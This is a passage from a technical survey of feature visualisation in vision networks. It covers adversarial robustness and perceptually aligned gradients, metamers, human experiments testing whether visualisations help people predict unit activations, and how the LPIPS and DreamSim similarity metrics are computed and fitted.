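They use a small model to explain what this does to a classifier. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained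 in the ordinary way will rely on that average. An attacker can then shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Each shift is small compared with the feature's normal variation, but the mean of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and the classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. Adversarial training leads to a classifier that uses the one strong feature instead and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

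The weak features are what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, which are predictive but easy to override. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this model any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. In real networks, too, robust training lowers ordinary accuracy when there is enough training data.

Adversarial training had an unexpected benefit for visualisation. Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and displayed it as an image, after only scaling it and clipping extreme values. The result looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other features that people notice. Such gradients are called perceptually aligned. When they moved a photograph much further along the gradient than training had, ordinary networks gave a noisy version of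 the same photograph, while robust networks often gave something that looked like another class. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory, and their evidence was again how the images looked.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) explicitly treat robust training as a prior on the features that a network learns. This prior makes it possible to rebuild an image approximately from its features and to visualise those features directly.

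A generator restricts the images the search can reach but keeps the original network, whereas robust training leaves the search unrestricted but changes the network. Robust training therefore removes the generator's influence on the picture, which is an advantage if the robust network is the one in use. If an ordinary network is in use, the clean picture shows what a different network responds to, one trained not to use some of what the original relies on.

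### Randomised smoothing

Aligned gradients might have been a peculiarity of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for them under another defence, randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average over noisy copies of the input:

F(x) = average of f(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The average cannot be computed exactly, so at each step Kaur and colleagues drew 20 noise samples, computed the gradient of the target class's logit for each noisy copy, and updated the image using the mean gradient. They used a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5, which is half the range from black to white. As with jitter, only the parts of the gradient that are consistent across the copies build up.

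When the search started from photographs of other things, it produced images that looked like the target class. At low noise (σ = 0.25), the target's features were scattered around the picture, while at high noise (σ = 1) the search tended to produce one coherent instance. Even at σ = 0.5, images made from scratch often lacked overall coherence. For example, a "solar dish" came out as several overlapping dishes. So robustness does not remove the repetition seen in the hand-designed methods.

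Two details weaken the claim that no prior was involved. The images made from scratch started as random draws from a distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so they already had some of its typical colours and layout. In the main experiments, the underlying network had also been trained on noisy photographs, so averaging was not the only difference from an ordinary classifier. Kaur and colleagues concluded that aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers, but said the cause was unclear.

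Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022) that training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients made them considerably more robust.

### The off-manifold explanation

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed a cause. They assume that photographs lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A small change to a photograph can move it along the surface, towards other plausible photographs, or off the surface, towards images that no camera would produce. The gradient g likewise splits into a part along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it.

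For very small random noise u, the output changes by about g·u, and the average squared change is proportional to ‖g‖². If the noise is only off the surface, it is proportional to ‖g_off‖². Therefore

(squared change from off-surface noise) / (squared change from all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The left side measures how sensitive the network is to off-surface noise, and the right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface. A network that is insensitive to off-surface noise must therefore have a gradient that lies nearly along the surface. If the gradient's component along the surface has length 1 and its component off the surface has length 3, the ratio is 9/10, and a picture of the gradient is mostly noise. If training reduces the off-surface component to 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.2.

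Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions, including along the surface. But the classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, whereas it can lose all sensitivity off the surface without getting worse at classifying photographs. Srinivas and colleagues add that an ideal classifier would respond only to the parts of a photograph that distinguish the classes, so its gradient would be zero over an irrelevant background.

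They tested this on small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell first, while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. They measured alignment by using LPIPS to compare each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the picture to make it more probable. Alignment rose, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined, so more robustness is not always better for visualisation.

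Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this pattern, and that the diffusion model only approximates the ideal classifier. Their measure of perceptual alignment is also somewhat odd because it involves no human viewers. It uses LPIPS in place of human judgement and a generative model in place of the correct answer. But unlike the earlier visual comparisons, their explanation makes predictions that could have failed. Researchers now rely on it in practice. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites the off-manifold result as a reason for using adversarially trained networks to measure distance between images.

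### Are an ordinary network's noisy images faithful to it?

Tsipras and colleagues applied the same procedure, with no regulariser, to robust and ordinary networks with the same kind of architecture, and only the ordinary networks produced noise. The noise cannot come entirely from strides, pooling or a poor optimiser, because those were present in both cases. Some of it comes from what ordinary training does to the weights, and a regulariser that removes that part hides a real property of the network.

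The noise need not matter when the network classifies photographs. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. For example, adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, because they depend only on differences between logits. But a search that maximises one logit, as Olah and colleagues preferred to do, will now maximise the original logit plus h, so two networks with identical probabilities could give completely different visualisations.

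Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how widely the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class can vary. For each class, they started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9, and repeated this to collect a large sample. They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the sample varies, using the formula (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where each λᵢ is the variance along one independent direction. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, the formula gives 10. The estimate was about 10 for photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that the network confidently assigned to the class. An ImageNet ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, with over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

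The figure is so large partly because the samples start as noise, which already varies in every direction, and an ordinary network needs only a small change to classify them confidently. The important finding is that such a small change is enough, because it means that images the network confidently assigns to any class lie close to almost any image. Salvatore and colleagues found the same in CLIP, where images matching a string of gibberish filled as many dimensions as images matching "a photo of a bedroom".

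A noisy visualisation thus accurately reflects the function that an ordinary network computes, which is enough for faithfulness as Zhou and colleagues define it. But it is poor evidence of what activates the unit on ordinary inputs, because it is one sample from an enormous set of images that hardly overlaps with photographs. Some of its patterns may be non-robust features that help the network with ordinary photographs, but viewers cannot tell which from the image.

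Robust networks reduce the problem without removing it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones tended to have fewer dimensions, but the most robust still had about 250. Recognisable samples appeared only in the most robust networks, and only for their lowest-dimensional classes. In one of these networks, those classes were horses (140 dimensions), dogs (133) and deer (80).

### Images that a network represents identically

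Another way to compare networks with people is to find different images that a network treats as the same and test whether people also see them as the same. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the later layers of ordinary networks pass this test. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021; published at AAAI 2023) traced most of the disagreement to the regulariser.

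They took a target photograph t and a starting image of random noise, and adjusted the noise to minimise

‖g(t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(t)‖ + λR(x)

where g(x) is the list of activations in the network's second-to-last layer. When the first part is close to zero, the network represents x and t almost identically, whatever x looks like. They ran the search in three versions. One had no regulariser. A "human-leaning" one combined total variation, blurring, Fourier preconditioning and small transformations, essentially the 2017 recipe. The third was adversarial, with R equal to minus the LPIPS distance between x and t, so that the search favoured images that should look as different from the target as possible.

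The study used 100 target images for each network. In a forced-choice test, viewers chose whether the finished image looked more like the target or the starting noise. A network that shares human invariances should score near 100%, and one that does not should score near 0%, because its images still look like the noise. In a second test, viewers matched finished images to one of three candidate targets, where guessing scores 33%. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers completed each survey.

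The people's answers were clear. For an ordinary ImageNet ResNet50 and no regulariser, they chose the target 5.3% of the time and matched 38% of images correctly. For the adversarially trained version they chose the target 99.5% of the time and matched 99%, or 97% when the three candidates were similar. To cover more networks and all three regularisers, Nanda and colleagues replaced the viewers with LPIPS. These are the percentages of images that it placed closer to the target:

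| Network | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet50, ordinary | 0 | 16.25 | 0 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, robust | 51 | 45.75 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, ordinary | 0 | 21.09 | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, robust | 63.25 | 79 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG16, robust | 0.25 | 41.41 | 1 |

Ordinary networks appear to share some human invariances when the search uses human-leaning priors, but not when it doesn't. Under the adversarial search, almost every network fails, robust or not. Nanda and colleagues conclude that these priors restrict the search too much and lead to overestimates of alignment, and they recommend comparing networks without a regulariser.

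The three columns are compatible, because each network has a vast set of images that it represents much as it does the target. The human-leaning search shows whether this set contains images that resemble the target to a viewer, and the adversarial search shows whether it contains images that do not. A network can have both kinds, as the robust ResNet18 does. The search without a regulariser shows what gradient descent reaches from noise, which is a fairer basis for comparison but still depends on the method. A feature visualisation made with strong priors has the same limitation as the human-leaning search. It shows that a natural-looking image can excite the unit, but not how many unnatural ones also do.

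The numbers depend heavily on LPIPS. In the survey without a regulariser, people chose the target for 99.5% of the robust ResNet50's images, but LPIPS chose it for only 54%. Nanda and colleagues averaged over versions of LPIPS built on different networks, and the table's figure of 51 has a standard deviation of 35 across those versions. LPIPS reliably separated robust ImageNet networks from ordinary ones, but its ranking of the three robust ones differed from people's. The human surveys covered only images made without a regulariser, so the other two columns have not been checked against human judgement. Such a check matters most for the adversarial column, because LPIPS was used both to guide the search and to score its results, so the optimiser may have found images that LPIPS scores wrongly. The printed examples look nothing like their targets, which suggests that the effect is real, but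 its size is uncertain.

Aligned perception evidently depends on architecture as well as robustness. The robust VGG16's accuracy under attack was 48%, close to the ResNet18's 51%, yet people chose the target for only 39% of its images, against 96% for the ResNet18. The best alignment came from networks with residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers) that learned without labels, by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph, some of them altered adversarially.

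### Matching several networks at once

Later work mostly calls such images metamers, a term from vision science for physically different stimuli that look the same. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a large 2023 study by Feather and colleagues, in which people tried to classify metamers from over a dozen vision networks. People did little better than chance on metamers from late layers. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable than any other change to the networks did, but not fully recognisable.

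Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, produced recognisable images from ordinary networks without a generator or robust training. Their program switches between four convolutional networks every ten steps, and the image has to match the target's activations in all of them. A pattern that works only because of a quirk in one network therefore doesn't improve the match in the other three. Other networks recognised the late-layer images about 42% of the time, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments. Because the images show what several networks have in common, they are of little use for studying the quirks of one.

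Lukas and colleagues also tried transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Images from a group of adversarially trained transformers looked natural and scored as natural on image-quality metrics, but other networks recognised them poorly. This shows that an image can become more natural while losing the details that identify its content. The recognition scores come only from networks, so human viewers might still recognise the images.

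## Experiments that test whether viewers can predict a unit's response

Researchers judged most of the methods described so far by looking at the pictures, and the viewers in Nanda and colleagues' surveys only compared pictures with one another. In 2020 a group based at the University of Tübingen began testing whether a person who has studied a visualisation can predict how the unit will respond to an image they have never seen. Researchers can check the prediction by running the new image through the network and measuring the unit's activation.

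A prediction test measures human interpretability and faithfulness together. Viewers will make confident wrong predictions if an image is easy to understand but misrepresents the unit, and they will guess if the image is faithful but unreadable. Perceptual realism isn't scored, though it may affect how well viewers predict.

### The 2020 experiment

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested images made with the 2017 Distill method. The network was again GoogLeNet, and each unit was a channel, with its activation averaged over the whole feature map.

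In a typical trial, the right side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate one unit, and the left side shows nine that push its activation as low as possible. Two photographs, called queries, appear in the middle. Both come from the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, one from those that activate the unit most and the other from those that activate it least. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. The program then reveals the answer. There is no time limit, and guessing scores 50%.

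The choice is easy if the images on the right are full of curved stripes, those on the left are smooth and blue, and the queries are a zebra and a clear sky. Many real trials were much less obvious, and Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the right answer.

The references were either synthetic images or photographs that produced extreme activations, and a control condition had none. Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline that a good visualisation method should beat. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 36 randomly chosen units and nine hand-picked for being interpretable. Participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without references they were close to chance. They were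 more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number and kind of references. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic references and 73% for photographs. With the full set of 18 images, it was 72% and 91%. Borowski and colleagues tried four layouts, and accuracy was higher with photographs in all of them. The 10 experts in this group did no better than the 13 laypeople. In the first experiment, the hand-picked units were only slightly easier than the random ones, so cherry-picking is probably not a big problem in published visualisations.

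Photographs were not better for every unit. For one unit, four of the ten participants in the first experiment answered correctly with synthetic references and nine with photographs, while for another unit the numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues thought the images in the less helpful set were, in each case, too varied for people to see what they had in common.

Before the main trials, they also asked each participant to rate how intuitively the synthetic images for a unit explained the photographs that excite it, using a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). All three units rated were from the hand-picked, interpretable set. The ratings varied widely between people and averaged near zero. When the second group repeated the ratings after the experiment, the average rose significantly for only one of the three units. A few people said the synthetic images were exhausting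 to understand. A researcher who relied on such impressions would have reached a conclusion that depended mostly on whom they asked, even though the same images clearly helped people predict a unit's response.

### Which occlusion leaves the higher activation?

Olah and colleagues argued that synthesis separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany them. The 2020 task hardly tests this claim. If a unit responds to birds, a viewer who wrongly thinks it detects branches will still tend to pick the right photograph, because birds often sit on branches.

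Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task in which this mistake would matter (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered part of it with a square 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the photograph's width. The square had the average colour of the pixels beneath it. A program tried every position for the square and kept the two copies with the highest and lowest activation. The viewer saw both copies, the original and nine references, and had to pick the copy with the higher activation. For the bird unit, one copy might hide the branch and the other the bird, and only a viewer who knew that the bird mattered would reliably choose the copy that hid the branch.

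Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference:

- synthetic images from the 2017 recipe
- photographs that strongly excite the unit
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that excites the unit most
- no references at all

The experiment covered 18 units. Workers were right 60% of the time without references and 66–67% with any of the four kinds of reference. Each group with references scored significantly higher than the group without, but the four did not differ significantly from one another. The two lead authors took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so careless workers do not explain the low scores.

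Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have done nearly as well by following a simple rule. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63% accuracy, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied region. The references therefore improved accuracy by at most about 4 points over these rules.

This is good evidence that synthetic images give people no special insight into causes, at least for this visualisation method and network, but weaker evidence that the four kinds of reference are equally useful. The blurred photographs came close to showing viewers which part mattered, yet they helped no more than the others, so the task may not be sensitive enough to distinguish good references from mediocre ones. A square of fixed size cannot cover exactly the area of a bird, and the two squares sometimes overlap. In some trials the two copies also had similar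 activations, and accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was small.

The advantage of photographs had disappeared, and the move from the laboratory to the internet was not the reason. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the 2020 task with 260 crowd workers on a subset of the original units, and photographs again won clearly:

| Task | Viewers | Synthetic | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
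| Two photographs, first laboratory experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Two photographs, second laboratory experiment, 18 references | 23 | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Two photographs, online | 130 per condition | 65% | 84% | not tested |
| Two occlusions, online | 50 per condition | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The difference probably comes from the task. Photographs may help people recognise the kind of scene a unit prefers, which helps them choose between two different scenes but not between two copies of the same one. However, the occlusion experiment also left out the weakly activating references, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the task.

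### Nine networks and a public dataset

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, which was already old. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph task again, this time on nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network they tested 84 randomly selected units, and 30 people judged each unit.

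With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved it. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthetic references helped less than photographs for all seven networks tested with both. The researchers left the two vision transformers out of this comparison because there was no generally accepted way to make visualisations for them.

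One of the seven networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With synthetic references, people predicted its units' responses significantly better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than those of any other network except GoogLeNet. Tsipras and colleagues had shown by eye that robust training produces cleaner images, and this result shows that such images also help people predict responses. Photographs still helped much more. GoogLeNet may have scored well partly because researchers had mostly tuned the visualisation recipe on that network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term automatically, but could not revisit all the other choices.

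With photographs, people's confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for almost every network, but with synthetic images this held for two networks at most. People usually could not tell whether they had understood a synthetic image or misread it, which is a good reason to distrust researchers' impressions of their own visualisations.

So far the queries had come from the extreme ends of the activation range. For two of the networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP, the researchers made the task harder by taking queries from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. A photograph at that level still activates the unit strongly, and only about 13,000 of ImageNet's training photographs would activate it more strongly. Yet accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. With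 photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

The harder task could be unfair if the strongest activations came from a separate group of images and had a different cause. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, so they considered the task reasonable. If they are right, a viewer who scores 80% on the easy version has learned what the images that activate the unit most look like, but little about how it responds to most others. Geirhos and colleagues' doubt about inferring a function from its peaks therefore applies to photographs as well as synthetic images.

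Testing people is also expensive. GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units, and the researchers estimated that testing them all would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. To help others develop automatic measures, they published their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). It contains over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks. Each response includes the person's choice, confidence and reaction time, along with the images they saw. Researchers have since used perceptual metrics to predict responses like these, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also proposes an automatic substitute for the human test.

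### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

The natural references came from the same collection as the queries and share their lighting, composition and typical surroundings, so viewers can match the two using details unrelated to the unit. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two reasons for using natural queries. First, explanations are mainly supposed to tell people how units behave on natural inputs. Second, supporters of synthesis claim that images free from the constraints of photography capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, those images should also help people predict the unit's response to photographs.

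The first reason is convincing if faithfulness concerns ordinary inputs, but the second is less convincing. A synthetic image might correctly show that the bird matters and the branch does not, but knowing this helps little in the task with two photographs. It does help in the occlusion task, where viewers did equally well with synthetic images and with photographs.

The experiments cannot establish that photographs helped viewers more because they look real, since photographs differ from the synthetic images in other ways. For example, the synthetic images produced activations about ten times as high as the strongest photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search early, at the activation level of the photographs, but the resulting images looked no more natural, had much less colour contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

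A better test of realism would compare synthetic images of the same units that differ only in how natural they look. Later evaluations instead compare whole visualisation methods, which usually differ in more than realism. For example, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a 174-person study of the MACO method, and *VITAL* (2025) includes a 58-person study.

### Getting the right answer by elimination

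In the zebra and sky example, a participant could ignore the stripes on the right and choose the zebra by elimination, because the sky resembles the smooth, blue images on the left. A few of Borowski and colleagues' participants reported using this strategy.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters by rerunning the task for two of the networks from the 2023 study. They replaced the strongly activating references with mid-range photographs, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These show almost nothing about what excites the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

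The shortcut therefore helps more with some networks than with others, which undermines comparisons between them. In 2023 the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues calculated that the ResNet-50 was 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer 27 points above its own, which reverses their order.

Elimination cannot fully explain why photographs beat synthetic images, because photographs also did better in 2020, when participants saw only strongly activating references. But because participants can use elimination, raw accuracy overstates how well they understand a unit. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so the size of the effect with synthetic references is unknown.

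The choice of unit is a second difficulty, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and then no picture will make its response easy to predict. This doesn't bias a comparison between two kinds of reference for the same neuron, but it can hide differences between networks, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) argued in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* after running a similar test on both neurons and learned directions.

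### Pointing, describing and grading

Colin and colleagues (2026) replace the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. Their units are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express each activation pattern as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the first task, people see a new photograph and click where they think the unit responds. In the second, they describe in a sentence what the unit responds to.

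The score for a click depends on a heatmap of how much each part of the photograph contributes to the activation. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

score = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If the average value is higher than 60% of the pixel values and someone clicks on a spot whose value is higher than 90% of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3/0.4, or 0.875. A click on a spot of average value always scores 0.5, whether the unit responds to one small patch or to half the photograph, so scores are comparable between units.

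The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. A transformer trained on labelled photographs had a median click score of 86 out of 100, against 71 for DINOv2, a more capable network trained without labels. People felt most confident describing DINOv2's units, but their descriptions agreed less than for any other network. Confidence was also a poor indicator of understanding for the synthetic images in 2023.

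Every participant saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and their heatmaps together, so the study compares networks but does not show how much the synthetic image contributed. Colin and colleagues also judged the plausibility of descriptions automatically, using CLIP to compare each one with patches of the photographs that excite the unit most.

Other recent experiments vary the protocol. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), people saw a group of 24 photographs from one end of a unit's range and chose which of two other groups matched it. The experiment used no synthetic images and had 33 to 38 participants for each version of the network. Some researchers still ask for opinions instead of predictions. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people without expertise in the field rated whether units were interpretable, answering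 "yes", "maybe" or "no".

The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closest to testing predictions on ordinary inputs. Participants saw five strongly activating photographs with a score printed on each patch, then filled in 16 scores for each of ten new photographs, five of which were random. They had to predict how strongly a unit responds and where, including on photographs to which it may not respond at all. But the study began with only 21 participants and covered two units, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water.

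## LPIPS and DreamSim as stand-ins for human viewers

To avoid the cost of experiments with people, researchers have tried to replace the viewer with a program that estimates how alike two images look. Two such programs, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, 2018) and DreamSim (2023), recur in work on feature visualisation. Their estimates match human judgements fairly well on the kinds of image used to build them. Feature visualisations are a different kind of image, and an optimiser may have shaped them in ways that no earlier test covered.

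### How LPIPS computes a distance

Simple formulas for comparing images often fail to match human judgement. For example, blurring a photograph changes most pixel values only slightly, but people see a large difference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, which instead compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network. One version uses AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers.

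The program runs both images through the network and records the activations at all five layers. At each position in a layer's map, the activations of the different channels form a list of numbers. The program divides each list by its length, so that only the relative strengths of the channels count. It then subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for that channel, squares the results and adds them up. Finally, it averages over the positions in each layer and sums over the layers:

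d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²

Here ŷₗ and ŷ₀ₗ are the two normalised lists at one position in layer l, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The inner sum runs over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions in the layer.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations (3, 4) at one position in the first image and (4, 3) at the same position in the second. Dividing each list by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). If both weights are 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the second channel's weight is 0.5, its difference shrinks to 0.1 before squaring, and the total is 0.05. Activations of (6, 8) in the second image would have contributed nothing, because they have the same proportions as (3, 4).

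LPIPS learns one weight for each of the 1,152 channels in the five AlexNet layers it uses. Zhang and colleagues did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a feature should never make two images count as more similar. After fitting, about 80% of the weights in the first layer were zero, compared with 28% in the fifth. A change that affects only zero-weight channels in the early layers therefore alters the distance only if it carries through to a later layer.

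### Fitting the weights to human choices

Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements to fit the weights. Most came from a forced-choice test in which a person saw a patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and picked the copy closer to the original. People took about three seconds per choice. Some distortions were familiar, such as blur, noise, small shifts and compression. The others came from 96 small networks that imitated the typical flaws of image-processing networks.

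In training, the program computes the distances d₀ and d₁ from the original to the two copies. A small extra network G turns this pair into a predicted probability that a person will choose one particular copy. If h is the share of people who chose it, training lowers

L = −h log G(d₀, d₁) − (1 − h) log(1 − G(d₀, d₁))

The loss is large when the prediction is confident and wrong, so the channel weights shift towards whatever separates the copies as people do.

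People often disagree about these choices, so no method can score 100%. If four out of five people prefer one copy, a method that picks it earns 80%. A person who picks it with the same 80% probability earns 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, on average. The scores below use this rule. The second column covers patches from real programs for sharpening, colouring and interpolating images, which played no part in the fitting:

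| Judge | Distortions | Real programs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Squared pixel differences | 68.9% | 60.3% |
| SSIM, a standard formula for image similarity | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Network with random weights | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| AlexNet, all channels weighted equally | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| AlexNet with fitted channel weights | 78.7% | 65.3% |
| AlexNet with every weight refitted | 80.6% | 64.3% |

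Most of LPIPS's improvement over SSIM comes from AlexNet's training on photographs, before any fitting to human choices. Networks trained without labels did about as well as classifiers. LPIPS therefore does not depend much on the particular people or distortions in the dataset, which makes it more credible as a general measure.

The last two rows matter for feature visualisation because they show that agreement with people can rise on one collection of images while falling on another. Refitting the whole network made it agree more with people on the distortions it had trained on, but less than plain AlexNet did on the real programs.

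Zhang and colleagues also worried that people might choose which kind of similarity to attend to. In a second experiment, they therefore asked a question with a correct answer. They showed people two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked whether the patches were the same. Methods that did well on the forced choice also tended to predict well which pairs people would confuse, with a correlation of 0.93 across methods.

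All these patches were 64 pixels square. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to limit the influence of what a picture shows, so their tests provide little evidence about how people compare whole scenes or objects.

### How DreamSim differs

DreamSim's developers wanted a metric that also responds to pose, layout and the general look of an object. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to make sets of three pictures. Each set came from a single short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. People then chose which of two pictures in a set was more similar to the third, the reference.

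The developers began with 100,000 of these triplets and showed them to new people in up to ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as someone disagreed with the earlier votes. About 20,000 triplets survived, with an average of seven unanimous votes each. The developers wanted to keep only the judgements that people make instinctively and agree on.

To compare two pictures, DreamSim runs each through three transformers. DINO learned from images without labels, while CLIP and OpenCLIP learned to match images to text. Each produces one list of numbers for the whole picture, and DreamSim joins the three into a list of 1,792. The distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

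D(x, x₀) = 1 − (f · f₀) / (‖f‖ ‖f₀‖)

DreamSim gives a distance of 0 when the two pictures' lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 1 when they are at right angles. Unlike LPIPS, it does not compare the pictures position by position, so an object can move without causing a mismatch at every point.

In fine-tuning, the developers adjusted a small number of added parameters, equal to about 0.67% of each model's size. For a triplet in which people chose picture 1 over picture 0, the loss is

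max(0, 0.05 − (d₀ − d₁))

If the distances are 0.30 for picture 0 and 0.28 for picture 1, DreamSim's ranking matches people's choice, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects the weights.

On triplets held back from training, DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time. The same three models agreed 90.8% of the time before fine-tuning, and LPIPS agreed 70.7% of the time. DreamSim's developers had removed every triplet that divided people, so the 96.2% measures performance only on cases where people agreed and is not comparable with the scores of around 70% on Zhang and colleagues' data.

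DreamSim's choices depended heavily on colour, shading and structure, and more on the foreground than the background. Fine-tuning also improved agreement with people on Zhang and colleagues' patches, but reduced it on a dataset about which kinds of object people consider alike, where appearance matters less. The training pictures mostly showed ordinary objects, and fewer than 0.5% contained human faces.

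### Realism needs a reference image

Both metrics compare two images, so using either to judge whether an image looks like a photograph requires a reference photograph, and the result depends largely on which one is chosen. A picture of a church and a picture of a golf ball are far apart under either metric, although both are natural. A slightly noisy copy of the church picture would be much closer to the original than the golf ball picture is.

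Some methods have an obvious reference image. When Nanda and colleagues searched for an image that a network represents in the same way as a target photograph, they could check whether the result looked like the target. Feature visualisation has no target, and the usual candidates for a reference, the photographs that excite the unit most, also contain whatever accompanies the feature. If a unit responds to snouts, an image containing only snouts may be an excellent visualisation and still be far from every photograph of a dog on a lawn.

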